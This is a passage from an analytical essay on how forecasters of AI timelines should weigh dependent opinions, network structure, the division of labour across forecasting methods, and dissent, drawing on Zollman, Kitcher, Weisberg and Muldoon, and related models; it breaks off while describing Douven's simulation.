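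In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but he thinks dependent opinions can sometimes add something, and finds the guru and rumour examples unconvincing as evidence that they can't. People choose whom to follow and which rumours to believe, and some choose well. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey similarly argues that someone can rely on an expert while still judging whether that expert is trustworthy and watching for signs of error. Suppose Bob follows Ann in this way, and would accept 90% of her correct forecasts but only 60% of her mistaken ones. His agreement multiplies the odds that her forecast is correct by 90/60, which moves the listener from 70% to 78%. If Bob had reached the same forecast from his own equally good evidence, the listener would have moved to 84%.

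Bob can be a useful judge of Ann without understanding her evidence. Goldman describes a layperson watching two experts debate, where one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. This is some sign of who knows more, though Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Bob would have better grounds if he checked Ann's past forecasts. But if a hundred people switch to her forecast because they all read the same published scores, they have made roughly one judgement of her, not a hundred.

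Barnett (2019), in *Belief dependence*, argues that if an observer could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief is no more evidence than one thinker's belief would be alone. Copying can make agreement predictable, but so can shared sources. If everyone who reads a certain set of reports comes away with a median of about 2035, another reader who does the same adds very little evidence, even if that reader has never heard anyone else's number.

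These views differ on how much evidence a convert to someone else's timeline adds. On Goldman's view, an admirer of Kokotajlo who would have adopted any date he published adds none. On Coady's and Lackey's views, an admirer who would have noticed bad reasoning adds some evidence that Kokotajlo is a good forecaster. On Barnett's view, the converts nobody expected count most, so listeners should be moved more when a long-standing sceptic of short timelines accepts one, or an advocate of short timelines accepts a long one, than when a friend of the forecaster is converted.

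Listeners should also ask how many people heard the argument and were not convinced. Suppose ten people like Bob hear Ann's forecast and judge it separately, and six accept it. A newcomer who meets only those six will think her case is strong. But about nine of the ten would have accepted the forecast if Ann were right, and about six if she were wrong. Someone who knew about all ten should give her forecast only a 9% chance of being right.

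## How close connections can settle a question too early

So far, each forecaster's evidence has been fixed, and copying has affected only how well the group uses it. But a group's opinions can also affect which evidence it collects. If everyone agrees that an approach is hopeless, nobody works on it, and nobody finds out if they were wrong. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) used simulations, based on a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, to show that honest researchers can make this mistake because they share their results too widely.

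### Four researchers and a new treatment

In Zollman's first example, four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They know how well the old treatment works, so using it again teaches them nothing about which is better. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, respectively. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only C and D try the new one.

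Suppose the new treatment is better, but both experiments come out slightly against it. Each such result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so it multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 40/60, or two-thirds.

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After everyone hears both results | If nobody shares results |
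|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

When everyone hears both results, all four end up below 50%. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so they never get the evidence that could show them it is better. The chance of two misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not heard about C's result, she would still have favoured the new treatment and run another experiment, with a 60% chance of a favourable result.

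The damage grows if the researchers keep experimenting and every experiment is equally reliable. A group that shares everything gives up once unfavourable results outnumber favourable ones by two, which is also when D would give up alone. The chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. C alone would give up once unfavourable results led by one, which has a 67% chance of happening. If C and D never shared results, the chance that both would eventually give up is 0.67 × 0.44, or about 30%. The chance is higher when they share everything because the group then makes one attempt instead of two separate ones. But the group still needs some communication, because otherwise A and B would never learn about the new treatment.

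### Cycles, wheels and complete networks

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers. Each starts with a random belief about whether the new method is better. In every round, they use the method they favour, see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A run ends when everyone is using the old method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

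In a complete network, every researcher sees everyone else's results. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring, and each sees only the results of the two people beside them. A wheel is a cycle with one extra person in the middle who exchanges results with everybody. A group of ten has 10 links in a cycle, 18 in a wheel and 45 in a complete network.

In 10,000 runs of each setting, the cycle found the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest to reach the right answer and the cycle the slowest. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, the success rate ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the average time to success from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. The best predictor of success was the share of possible links that a network contained, and networks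 with a smaller share did better. Concentrating the links in a few people made no difference, so the wheel did worse than the cycle because it had more links, not because it had a centre.

Sparse networks are more reliable because one researcher's unlucky results reach fewer others. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers switched methods in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one researcher was still trying the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it in the next round.

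A sparse network therefore keeps both methods in use for longer, which gives the evidence time to favour the better one. This period of using several approaches is called transient diversity, and it has to end with the group settling on one. In Zollman's 2010 version of the model, researchers can also start with very firm opinions. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, note that when these stubborn researchers also have few links, they learn so slowly that the group looks like one that will never agree.

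In the 2007 model, a group can permanently drop an unfamiliar method that is better than the old one, but it is very unlikely to settle on one that is worse, because people who try a worse method keep getting evidence against it. For AI timelines, the unfamiliar method could be one that gives later or earlier dates.

### Where the effect disappears

In Zollman's simulations, the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran them with success rates for the new method of up to 70%, groups of 4 to 100 people, and different amounts of data per round. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared when it succeeded 52.5% of the time or more.

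This is because the evidence is much clearer when the new method's advantage is larger. If the new method succeeds 50.1% of the time, a batch of 1,000 trials has a 46% chance of producing fewer than 500 successes, so a single batch is little better than a coin toss. At 52.5%, the chance is only about 5%. Misleading results are then too rare to convince a whole group, however closely connected it is.

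Larger groups also gained less from sparse networks. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, groups in the complete network found the better method 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Groups in the cycle always found it but took 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long.

Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting in which the cycle did worse than the complete network. They concluded that sparse networks help when the problem is hard, meaning that the group is small, each round produces little data, and the methods perform almost equally well. That makes Zollman's remedy awkward, because researchers would see less of one another's data when data are scarce. They could instead share all their data but keep testing a method that looks worse, or demand more evidence before abandoning it.

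Later simulations support these alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes one by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which a complete network outperforms sparser ones if researchers test the method they don't favour often enough. In a model by Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja, it is enough for researchers to hesitate before switching methods. In these models, therefore, more communication is harmful only when nothing else keeps the less popular method in use.

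### The ulcer story

Modellers' favourite real example was research on peptic ulcers. In the usual account, doctors in the early twentieth century thought either stomach acid or bacteria might cause ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined samples from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria. His stain doesn't show the relevant bacteria well, but the study was so widely read that researchers gave up on the bacterial explanation for decades. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was the main cause. Zollman used the story in 2010 to illustrate how one misleading result can sway a whole field.

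Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*, checked whether anyone was still pursuing the bacterial explanation when Palmer's study appeared. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just included them in a list. The word "acid", or a word that includes it, appeared in 145. Researchers had mostly abandoned the bacterial explanation before Palmer published, so his study can't have been the main reason they did.

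The search covered only papers in one medical database, and the researchers could not obtain all of them. It also doesn't show why interest in bacteria had faded. Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons, including other laboratories' failure to reproduce early bacterial findings, the success of acid-reducing surgery, and a fashion for blaming stress. Some of those ideas may have spread too easily through a close-knit profession, but nobody has shown that they did.

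Radomski and colleagues also doubt that modellers can find a replacement for the ulcer case. They would need a case where scientists were pursuing the better theory and dropped it mainly because a misleading result had spread widely. When scientists reject a good theory too early, the field usually splits and keeps arguing, which preserves both approaches.

The paper also raises the objection that a widely read study attracts critics as well as followers. Zollman's simulated researchers can't notice that a colleague used the wrong stain, but real readers can notice such mistakes, as critics did when they questioned Bio Anchors' estimate of algorithmic progress. People still quoted its forecast of the 2050s, so wide circulation helped expose the mistake but didn't prevent it from spreading.

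### What happens when people share estimates

Estimation experiments test a different kind of influence, in which participants see one another's answers instead of new data. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 people answer factual questions and revise their estimates over five rounds. Between rounds, some saw the average of other people's answers, some saw all the answers, and a control group saw none. Seeing other people's answers made the estimates more alike but did not make the group as a whole more accurate. The truth often ended up near the edge of the narrower range, and people became more confident without good reason.

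Suppose five forecasters have medians of 2029, 2033, 2036, 2042 and 2050, and the milestone will arrive in 2031. Their average is 2038. If each moves halfway towards that average, the medians become roughly 2034, 2036, 2037, 2040 and 2044. The average is still 2038, and their average error has fallen from 7.8 years to 7. But an outsider who hears the new medians would think that none of the five considered 2031 a likely date, although two originally had medians within two years of it.

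The group's final estimate also depends on who listens to whom. Suppose the five exchange medians repeatedly, and each time everyone adopts the average of their own number and the numbers they hear. In a ring or a complete network, everyone has the same influence, and the group settles on 2038. If everyone listens only to one central person, who listens to all of them, that person's original median gets 5/13 of the weight and each of the others gets 2/13. The group then settles on about 2036 if the 2029 forecaster is in the center, and about 2041 if the 2050 forecaster is.

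Becker, Brackbill and Centola tested networks of this kind in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). People estimated quantities, saw their contacts' average answer and revised their own. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate. In centralised networks, where one person had far more contacts than the rest, the average tended to move towards that person's first guess, whether or not the guess was good. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber also found in an experiment that well-connected people pull a group towards their initial opinions, as Zollman notes in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025).

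These results seem to conflict with those of Lorenz and colleagues, but the outcome depends partly on how far different people move. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, people who began closer to the truth tended to revise less. If the 2029 and 2033 forecasters in the example had moved only a quarter of the way, the average would have improved slightly, from 2038 to about 2037. On a factual question, people who know more than others often realise it, so it makes sense for them to revise less. It is much less clear that the people most confident about AI timelines are closer to the truth.

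In other experiments, people have to search for good solutions, which is closer to Zollman's model. Wu and O'Connor describe one by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, in which teams of six built new technologies out of earlier ones. Teams whose members could all see every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies. Less connected teams were much more likely to reach them because they tried several paths and later combined what they had found. But Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that less connected groups generally did worse. Rosenstock and colleagues point to an experiment in which having fewer connections seemed to help only with harder searches, which is consistent with their own simulations.

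In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of a large programme of standardised experiments. They looked more closely at 2,493 claims that had at least two published findings. Claims from centralised communities, where the same authors contributed to many of the papers and used similar methods, replicated less often than claims that separate teams had studied using a variety of methods.

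The study covers real scientists and has a large sample, but it can't show that centralisation caused the failures, because some topics may both attract small communities and be harder to study. Even if centralisation was the cause, the likely mechanism is again correlated errors, in which the same authors and methods produce the same mistakes. The study is good evidence that agreement within a close-knit group is worth less than it seems, but it provides little evidence on whether such groups abandon good ideas too early.

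### Who is connected to whom in AI forecasting

The available evidence suggests that a few well-connected AI forecasters have a large audience. Respondents to Clarke's 2022 survey deferred mostly to a handful of sources. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish forecasts together, and Cotra has thanked both for their input.

This looks more like a wheel than a ring, but it is too little evidence to establish the network's shape. Clarke asked whom people deferred to, and a person can defer to someone they have never spoken to. A map of the network would also need to record who talks to whom, who reads whom, and whether they pass on evidence or only conclusions. In Zollman's model, linked agents share all their raw results, and the group can still reach the wrong conclusion. Two people who discuss timelines may share only a median, which adds the problems of copying and double counting.

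### Evidence that arrives anyway

Zollman's model fits AI timelines badly in one important way. His researchers get stuck because their beliefs determine which evidence they produce. He notes in a footnote that passive observers would not have this problem, because evidence about the abandoned treatment could still reach them.

Forecasters mostly observe AI progress passively. Companies release new models, METR measures them, and customers pay for them whether forecasters expect human-level AI in 2028 or 2060. In the four-researcher example, if someone else had kept testing the new treatment, favourable results would eventually have outnumbered unfavourable ones by enough to persuade all four. With evidence of this kind, more sharing just gives everyone more data.

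Many people accepted Cotra's forecast of transformative AI in the 2050s, but their agreement did not slow AI progress, and most of them later moved to earlier dates. If progress had stalled instead, people with short timelines would have seen that too. Zollman's result therefore gives forecasters little reason to avoid discussing new benchmark scores or revenue figures with one another.

A single result can also bear on several views at once. For example, people who expect AI soon and people who don't can both use a measurement of how long a task AI can complete as evidence. Wu and O'Connor note that Zollman's model normally assumes that testing one option reveals nothing about the others. They add that a group needs less diversity when this assumption is false.

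Some evidence still depends on what people believe, because someone has to decide it is worth collecting. METR, for example, needs skilled people to attempt hundreds of tasks to find out how long they take. Forecasters' expectations are also permanently lost unless they write them down before a model comes out. Few did so before the gloom of autumn 2025.

### Which forecasting methods survive

The model fits best where people's beliefs determine which forecasting methods they build and fund. A serious method takes months to develop, and few people do this work. If they all come to prefer one approach, the others may go without data, updates or money, and nobody will learn how well those approaches would have done.

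For example, the obvious next step for people who considered Bio Anchors the best report available was to adjust its settings, as Davidson's successor model did. The report was weakest on algorithmic progress, and better measurements of it would have helped far more, but someone first had to think the subject worth studying.

Forecasters may have made a similar choice when they relied on METR's time horizons and neglected older methods, such as surveys of experts. Superforecasters underestimated recent progress, so funders might reasonably lose interest in general forecasting methods too. But those methods could still be better at predicting whether progress will stall before AI can do everything, and researchers won't find out unless someone maintains them. The same would be true of a method that gave very early dates and fell out of favour after one disappointing year.

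This part of forecasting also has the features that Rosenstock and colleagues associate with hard problems. The group is small, and useful feedback is scarce, since scores on short-range questions may reveal little about the accuracy of AGI forecasts. Rival methods may perform about equally well for years. A few unlucky results could therefore lead everyone to drop a good method, as happened with the four medical researchers.

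Even so, a forecasting method that has fallen out of use is easier to revive than a medical treatment, because people can rerun it with newer data, as John Crox did with Davidson's model. The permanent losses are data that nobody recorded and methods that nobody thought to build.

It is also hard to say how long a group should keep using several methods, because the answer depends on the timeline itself. A five-year comparison of methods will finish too late to be useful if AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, but a better forecast would be well worth the time if that is still twenty years away. People with short timelines therefore have more reason to settle quickly on one method, and if they do, they will have fewer chances to discover that their timelines were too short.

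A group can keep some of the benefits of separation without the long delay. Wu and O'Connor describe how four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project worked in isolation to produce images of a black hole, each with its own method, and compared the images only at the end. Because the images were similar, the scientists could be more confident that no team had simply adopted another's mistake. Forecasters could use this approach by giving two or three teams the same public data and a few months to build models before they see one another's dates.

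## Spreading people across rival approaches

If forecasters want to keep several methods in use, they have to decide how many people should work on each. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who all want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. Each chemist sensibly chooses X-rays, and they never find the structure, because only the models could have revealed it.

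Kitcher also gives a real case from the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no force was strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks this benefited geology, even if du Toit was unreasonable to back the theory on the evidence then available.

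### Ten researchers and two methods

Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods, of which at most one can work. With n people working on it, the favourite succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/2)) and the other method with probability 0.4(1 − e^(−n/2)). Each person who joins a method raises its chance of success by less than the person before, and that chance approaches 60% for the favourite and 40% for the other. Since the methods can't both succeed, the group's chance of success is the sum of the two.

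| People on the favourite | People on the other method | Group's chance of success | Credit chance for each person on the favourite | Credit chance for each person on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.6% | 6.0% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 75.1% | 6.6% | 15.7% |
| 8 | 2 | 84.2% | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 89.3% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| 6 | 4 | 91.6% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 91.8% | 11.0% | 7.3% |

The tenth person to join the favourite method raises the chance of success by only a quarter of a percentage point. Working alone on the other method, the same person would add almost 16 points. If the ten researchers ask only which method is more likely to work, they will all choose the favourite and succeed about 60% of the time. If they split five and five, they will succeed about 92% of the time.

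Kitcher's formula for the best number of people on the favourite is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k, where N is the number of researchers, k measures how quickly a method responds to extra people (here 1/2), and p₁ and p₂ are the highest chances of success the favourite and its rival can reach. The formula gives 5.4 for this example. Splitting the group makes more sense when it is large, when a few people are enough to give a method a fair trial, or when the methods are about equally promising.

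The benefit is this large partly because at most one method can work. If both methods could work, and their successes were independent, the five-five split would succeed 72% of the time, which is still better than 60% but by much less.

Kitcher applies similar reasoning to rival theories, where everyone may end up backing the wrong one. Suppose a group gives one view of AI a 60% chance of being right and its rival 40%. Acting together on the favoured view is worth 10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, an average of 2. Splitting up to test both views has a 50% chance of settling the question, which is worth only 6 because the answer comes later. That averages 3, so the group should split. If it gave the favoured view 70%, acting at once would average 4, so it should stop testing.

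### Credit for being first

People may spread across rival approaches without anyone asking them to. Kitcher imagines ten researchers who choose between two methods and care only about winning a prize. He assumes that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all ten work on the favourite, each has a 6% chance. The first to switch to the other method would have almost 16%, so somebody switches, and others follow until six work on the favourite and four on the other. Nobody then gains by switching, because someone on the favourite would drop from 9.5% to 7.3%, and someone on the other method from 8.6% to 8.3%. The group now has a 91.6% chance of success, which is almost the best possible.

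Sometimes one person can't make a neglected method worthwhile. If one person working on it would give it only a 4% chance of success, nobody would give up a 6% chance on their current method to try it alone. If two people would raise its chance to 14%, a pair who switched together would have a 7% chance each. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help because they can move a whole team at once.

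Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used a similar model to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Repeating a discovery adds little, so society benefits when researchers spread out instead of all chasing the same result. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains that the rule encourages this by drawing researchers towards projects with fewer competitors as well as projects that are likely to succeed. Strevens also considered rewarding each person for how much they raise their project's chance of success, which would produce the ideal five-five split in the example.

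These results assume that researchers know what everyone else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easy project and a hard one with the same payoff and maximum chance of success. With that many scientists, most should work on the hard project. When each scientist could see only half the distance needed to see everyone, most chose the easy one. When they could see less than about 30% of that distance, nobody worked on the hard one. Each scientist saw only a few colleagues on the easy project and concluded that it needed more help.

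Competition for credit can't fully correct a shared mistake either. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens notes that when researchers overrate a programme, crowding discourages some from joining but doesn't correct the error, so too many can still end up there. Suppose the ten researchers wrongly believe that the highest chances of the two methods are 70% and 30%. If they are seeking the prize, they will settle at eight to two, and the group's true chance of success will be 84%. If they believe the figures are 80% and 20%, all ten will join the favourite.

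Credit also does not always go to the person who was first. Rubin and Schneider argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that scientists credit whoever they first hear made a discovery, which favours well-connected people. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, and hardly anyone noticed. John Bell independently found the flaw in 1964 and got the credit. A little-known forecaster with an unpopular method has reason to expect that their discoveries will also be overlooked and later credited to someone else.

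### Followers and mavericks

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, everyone knows in advance which methods exist. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) simulates scientists who have to discover them. It represents a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is one specific way of studying the topic, and its height is the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat, with nothing important to learn, but it has two hills. The scientists start on the flat part.

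Some scientists, called "controls", use only their own results to look for higher ground. Followers prefer squares that others have already explored, while mavericks avoid them. Ten controls found both summits in 95 of 100 runs, though often slowly. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers did so only 12% of the time. Groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding a few mavericks to a group of followers also seemed to help the followers, so Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a mixture.

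Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found a one-symbol mistake in the program. Followers were meant to move to an explored square only if it was better than their own, but the code also let them move to an equally good one. On flat ground, the square a follower had just left was always equally good, so most followers stepped back and forth between two squares for the whole simulation.

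With the mistake corrected, mavericks no longer helped followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the valuable squares in 1,000 rounds. With 50 mavericks added, the followers explored 21%. The whole group explored more, but only because the mavericks did their own exploring. Followers also hindered the mavericks, 50 of whom explored 19% of the valuable squares alongside 100 followers but only 12% alongside 400.

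Alexander and colleagues also found an error in the controls, which stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. Simulated scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill, then climbed it, found both summits about 24 times as quickly as the controls. In groups of more than about 30, mavericks were no longer better at finding both summits than a "swarm" whose members stayed near their colleagues without doing exactly the same work. On more rugged landscapes, learning from others helped only in some circumstances, and researchers might be unable to tell whether they were in them.

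In Weisberg and Muldoon's results, the best group contained only mavericks, so their model gave no reason to mix mavericks with followers. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed this to unrealistic assumptions and built a new model, in which some scientists explore new areas and others "extract" what remains to be learned near existing work. Mixed groups did better in this model, unless scientists were too inflexible in choosing new topics and knew too little about work unlike their own. Dividing the work this way helped more when scientists were more flexible and better informed.

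This need not contradict Zollman's finding that researchers can do better by sharing fewer results, because forecasters can know who is working on which method without adopting that person's dates. Simulations by Thoma and by Muldoon and Weisberg give reasons to share widely who is working on which method, while Zollman's give a reason not to let a few early results decide which methods survive.

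None of these simulations gives forecasters a number they could use. One wrong symbol changed a main conclusion of the best-known model, and the results of its replacements depend on how the modellers designed the landscape. Kitcher's point about diminishing returns is simpler and safer to apply.

### Five ways to forecast AGI

Forecasters have at least five approaches to divide among themselves.

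| Approach | What it starts from | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computation-based models | How much computation AI needs and when developers can afford it | An error in a growth rate, as in Bio Anchors |
| Trend extrapolation | Measured progress, such as METR time horizons | A change in the trend, or a gap between the test and real work |
| Economic models | How automating some tasks changes research, investment and output | Abilities that appear before they affect the economy |
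| Expert surveys | The judgement of many specialists | Errors that the specialists share, and effects of question wording |
| Arguments from missing abilities | Things that people can do and AI can't | Abilities that arrive sooner than expected |

Assigning two people to each approach wouldn't produce five independent forecasts, because the approaches borrow from one another. The AI Futures Project, for example, used METR's trend to set a quantity in a computation-based model. Studying an assumption that several methods share may be more useful. In 2020 that assumption was the rate of algorithmic progress, and in November 2026 it was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

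A neglected approach can also catch errors that popular ones can't. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a research project instantly, but people must do the other 20% at their old speed. The project will go at most five times as fast. Someone who extrapolates AI's scores on the first 80% will miss that limit, but an economic model should include it.

Kitcher assumes that people can recognise a right answer when a method produces one, as chemists can with the structure of a molecule. Nobody can yet do this with the date of AGI, so if five teams produce five dates, the community won't know which to believe. Spreading forecasters across methods therefore helps mainly if the methods also make predictions that people can check within a year or two, or if their errors differ enough that averaging cancels some of them.

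### Dissenters with short timelines, before 2023

Who counts as a dissenter depends on the group and the year. When Cotra's Bio Anchors put the median at 2052, Kokotajlo's 2029 was a dissenting forecast. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that by November 2026, many people in AI safety and effective altruism had come to agree that AI would probably automate most AI research within a few years. Someone in those circles who now expects AGI in 2050 is a dissenter, although 2050 is the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

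Kokotajlo's most useful contribution was a scenario he wrote in 2021 about how AI would develop up to 2026. Readers could compare it with events as they happened, and Williams thinks it has been surprisingly accurate. Forecasters with better general records did much worse on some of the same developments. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. It is too early to judge Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts. His later scenario, AI 2027, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, so he has been more accurate about the direction of progress than about its pace.

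Eliezer Yudkowsky correctly expected faster progress than Cotra did, though he backed this with only a half-serious bet and no model of his own. People could infer from his dissent that they should shorten their timelines, but it gave them little help in deciding by how much.

### Dissenters with long timelines, since 2023

In the online discussion *AI Timelines*, Ege Erdil thought it would take 40 years for AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs, about three times as long as Cotra expected. Erdil also helped build GATE, an economic model that links investment in computing to automation and growth.

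Erdil may since have changed his view. Dean Valentine writes in a footnote to *Cold Takes* (Valentine, 2026), a LessWrong post of 29 November, that he had planned to cite Erdil as a critic of short timelines but found that Erdil seemed to agree with him in a new interview. The footnote doesn't make clear whether they agree about dates or only that people with short timelines are serious. Valentine thinks that AI better than top experts will probably arrive within three years, and gives it about a 20% chance by the end of 2027. If Erdil now holds a similar view, that is stronger evidence than another endorsement from someone who always expected AGI soon. GATE would still be useful, because other people can change its settings and see the results.

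Dissenters with long timelines have also offered bets. Valentine links to an old LessWrong post whose authors challenged people with short timelines to bet against them, and implies that it aged badly without discrediting anyone. Even a losing bet of this kind is useful because the authors had to say in advance what would count against them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, and that it will take decades to change the economy because organisations adapt slowly. They also helped create CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Kapoor declared the benchmark solved in December 2025. People who doubted that agents could do such work got evidence that they could from a test that sceptics had helped build.

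Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is harder to judge. Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is progressing quickly but doubt that it will transform the world within a few years. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue grew faster than forecasters expected in 2026, which is some evidence against slow adoption. But a company can buy AI long before it reorganises its work, so the claim could still be right.

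Williams contrasts these sceptics with people who said that AI could not do things it was already doing, or that deep learning was about to stop improving. An argument from a missing ability is useful only while AI really lacks that ability. Properly limited, such arguments can help people on either side. Valentine, who has a short timeline, uses one in arguing that AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence of its general ability, because mathematical proofs suit current training methods extremely well.

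### Rewards for disagreeing

Forecasters have reasons to stay close to the views of people around them, since being wrong alone may damage a reputation more than being wrong with everyone else. Valentine was responding in part to a claim that the AI research community would be discredited if AGI did not arrive soon. Funders can also draw people toward the same view without intending to, and one Open Philanthropy staff member reportedly withheld an opinion so that grantees would not adopt it. Nobody appears to have measured how often such pressure changes people's timelines.

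People who want to be first have little reason to check someone else's work. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that giving all the credit to the first discoverer systematically discourages replication. The same incentive could leave a community with many new timeline models and few people looking for mistakes in the old ones. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model with newer data was simple to describe and very informative, but a forecaster who wants attention would do better to publish a new model.

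Valentine's main complaint is that LessWrong rewards disagreement too much. People take part by offering a unique perspective on AI, and those who have nothing to add stay quiet. As a result, almost every defensible view gets a post, whether or not the best-informed members take it seriously. Valentine admits adding to the problem by not bothering to state points of agreement, and tries to make up for it by listing several beliefs that most readers already share.

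Forum posts can make dissent look more common than it is. Suppose 90 of a forum's 100 members hold the common view and ten disagree. If three of the 90 and five of the ten write one post each, a visitor will see more posts against the common view than for it. If many of the 90 also copied their view, the consensus rests on too few independent forecasts.

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, a scientist gets credit for a neglected method only if it works, but a forum user can win approval for a new idea before anyone has tested it. If three of the ten researchers in the earlier example pursued a novel method that could not work, the group's best possible chance of success would fall from 92% to 83%.

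Disagreement can still make people work harder when they have to persuade one another with results. *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (Bonomi, 2025) models two colleagues who work on a project over two periods and know each other's opinions of the available methods. If only one method exists, the colleague who believes in it works harder at first, hoping an early success will convince the other. The doubter works less, but the believer's extra effort more than makes up for it. If there are two equally good methods and each colleague prefers a different one, both have a reason to work harder, and they produce more on average than any pair who agree. The benefit disappears if each wrongly assumes that the other agrees, so the team loses it when dissenters keep quiet.

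This model fits forecasting only where early successes are possible. Two people who disagree about the next year's benchmark results or revenue can each try to make the better prediction, but if they disagree only about whether AGI will arrive in 2035 or 2060, they can argue for years without either producing a result that should change the other's mind.

### When a maverick adds information

A maverick can be useful even with a small chance of being right. Suppose the second method in the earlier example had at most a 1% chance of working, instead of 40%. Moving one of the ten researchers to it would still help slightly, adding 0.39 percentage points to the overall chance of success and subtracting 0.26. Moving a second person would lower the overall chance. The case for having a few people try unlikely ideas is therefore much stronger than the case for having many do so, and it depends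 on nobody else already doing the same work.

An unusual date adds little if it comes from the same graph or model as everyone else's, so a forecaster who reaches the usual date by a different method may add more. Alexander and colleagues similarly distinguish people who work on different things from people who choose their work in different ways. A community can have people working on different things without recruiting anyone who enjoys being contrary.

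Luck can also make a maverick look well informed. If twenty people each pick a different year from 2027 to 2046, and AGI arrives in one of those years, one of them will be exactly right, whatever they know. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario deserves more credit than a single correct date would, because it described several years of developments and could have been wrong about many of them.

A dissenter's objections are informative only if he is also willing to agree. Suppose a community's forecasts are right 70% of the time, and Omar disputes 80% of the wrong ones but only 30% of the right ones. When he disputes a forecast, a listener should lower its chance of being right from 70% to 47%. If he disputed every forecast, his objections would give the listener no reason to move from 70%. When Omar is selective, his agreement should raise a forecast's chance to 89%, so a forum where he posts only his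 objections misses much of the information he could provide.

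## Whether groups learn more when members do not conciliate

Once a dissenter like Omar has explained his objections, he and the others can move towards one another's forecasts or keep their own. The restaurant example was about what each of two diners should believe after a single disagreement, but forecasters disagree repeatedly as new evidence arrives. In 2010 the philosopher Igor Douven used a simulation to compare groups that always conciliate with groups that always hold firm.

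### Douven's simulation

Each agent tries to estimate an unknown number between 0 and 1. In every round, each agent gets a noisy reading of that number and combines it with the average opinion of all the agents who already roughly agree with them. Douven and Kelp (2011), in *Truth Approximation, Social Epistemology, and Opinion Dynamics*, give the rule. Without their optional weights for reputation, it is:

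new opinion of i = α × (average opinion of all agents within ε of i, including i) + (1 − α) × (τ + noise)

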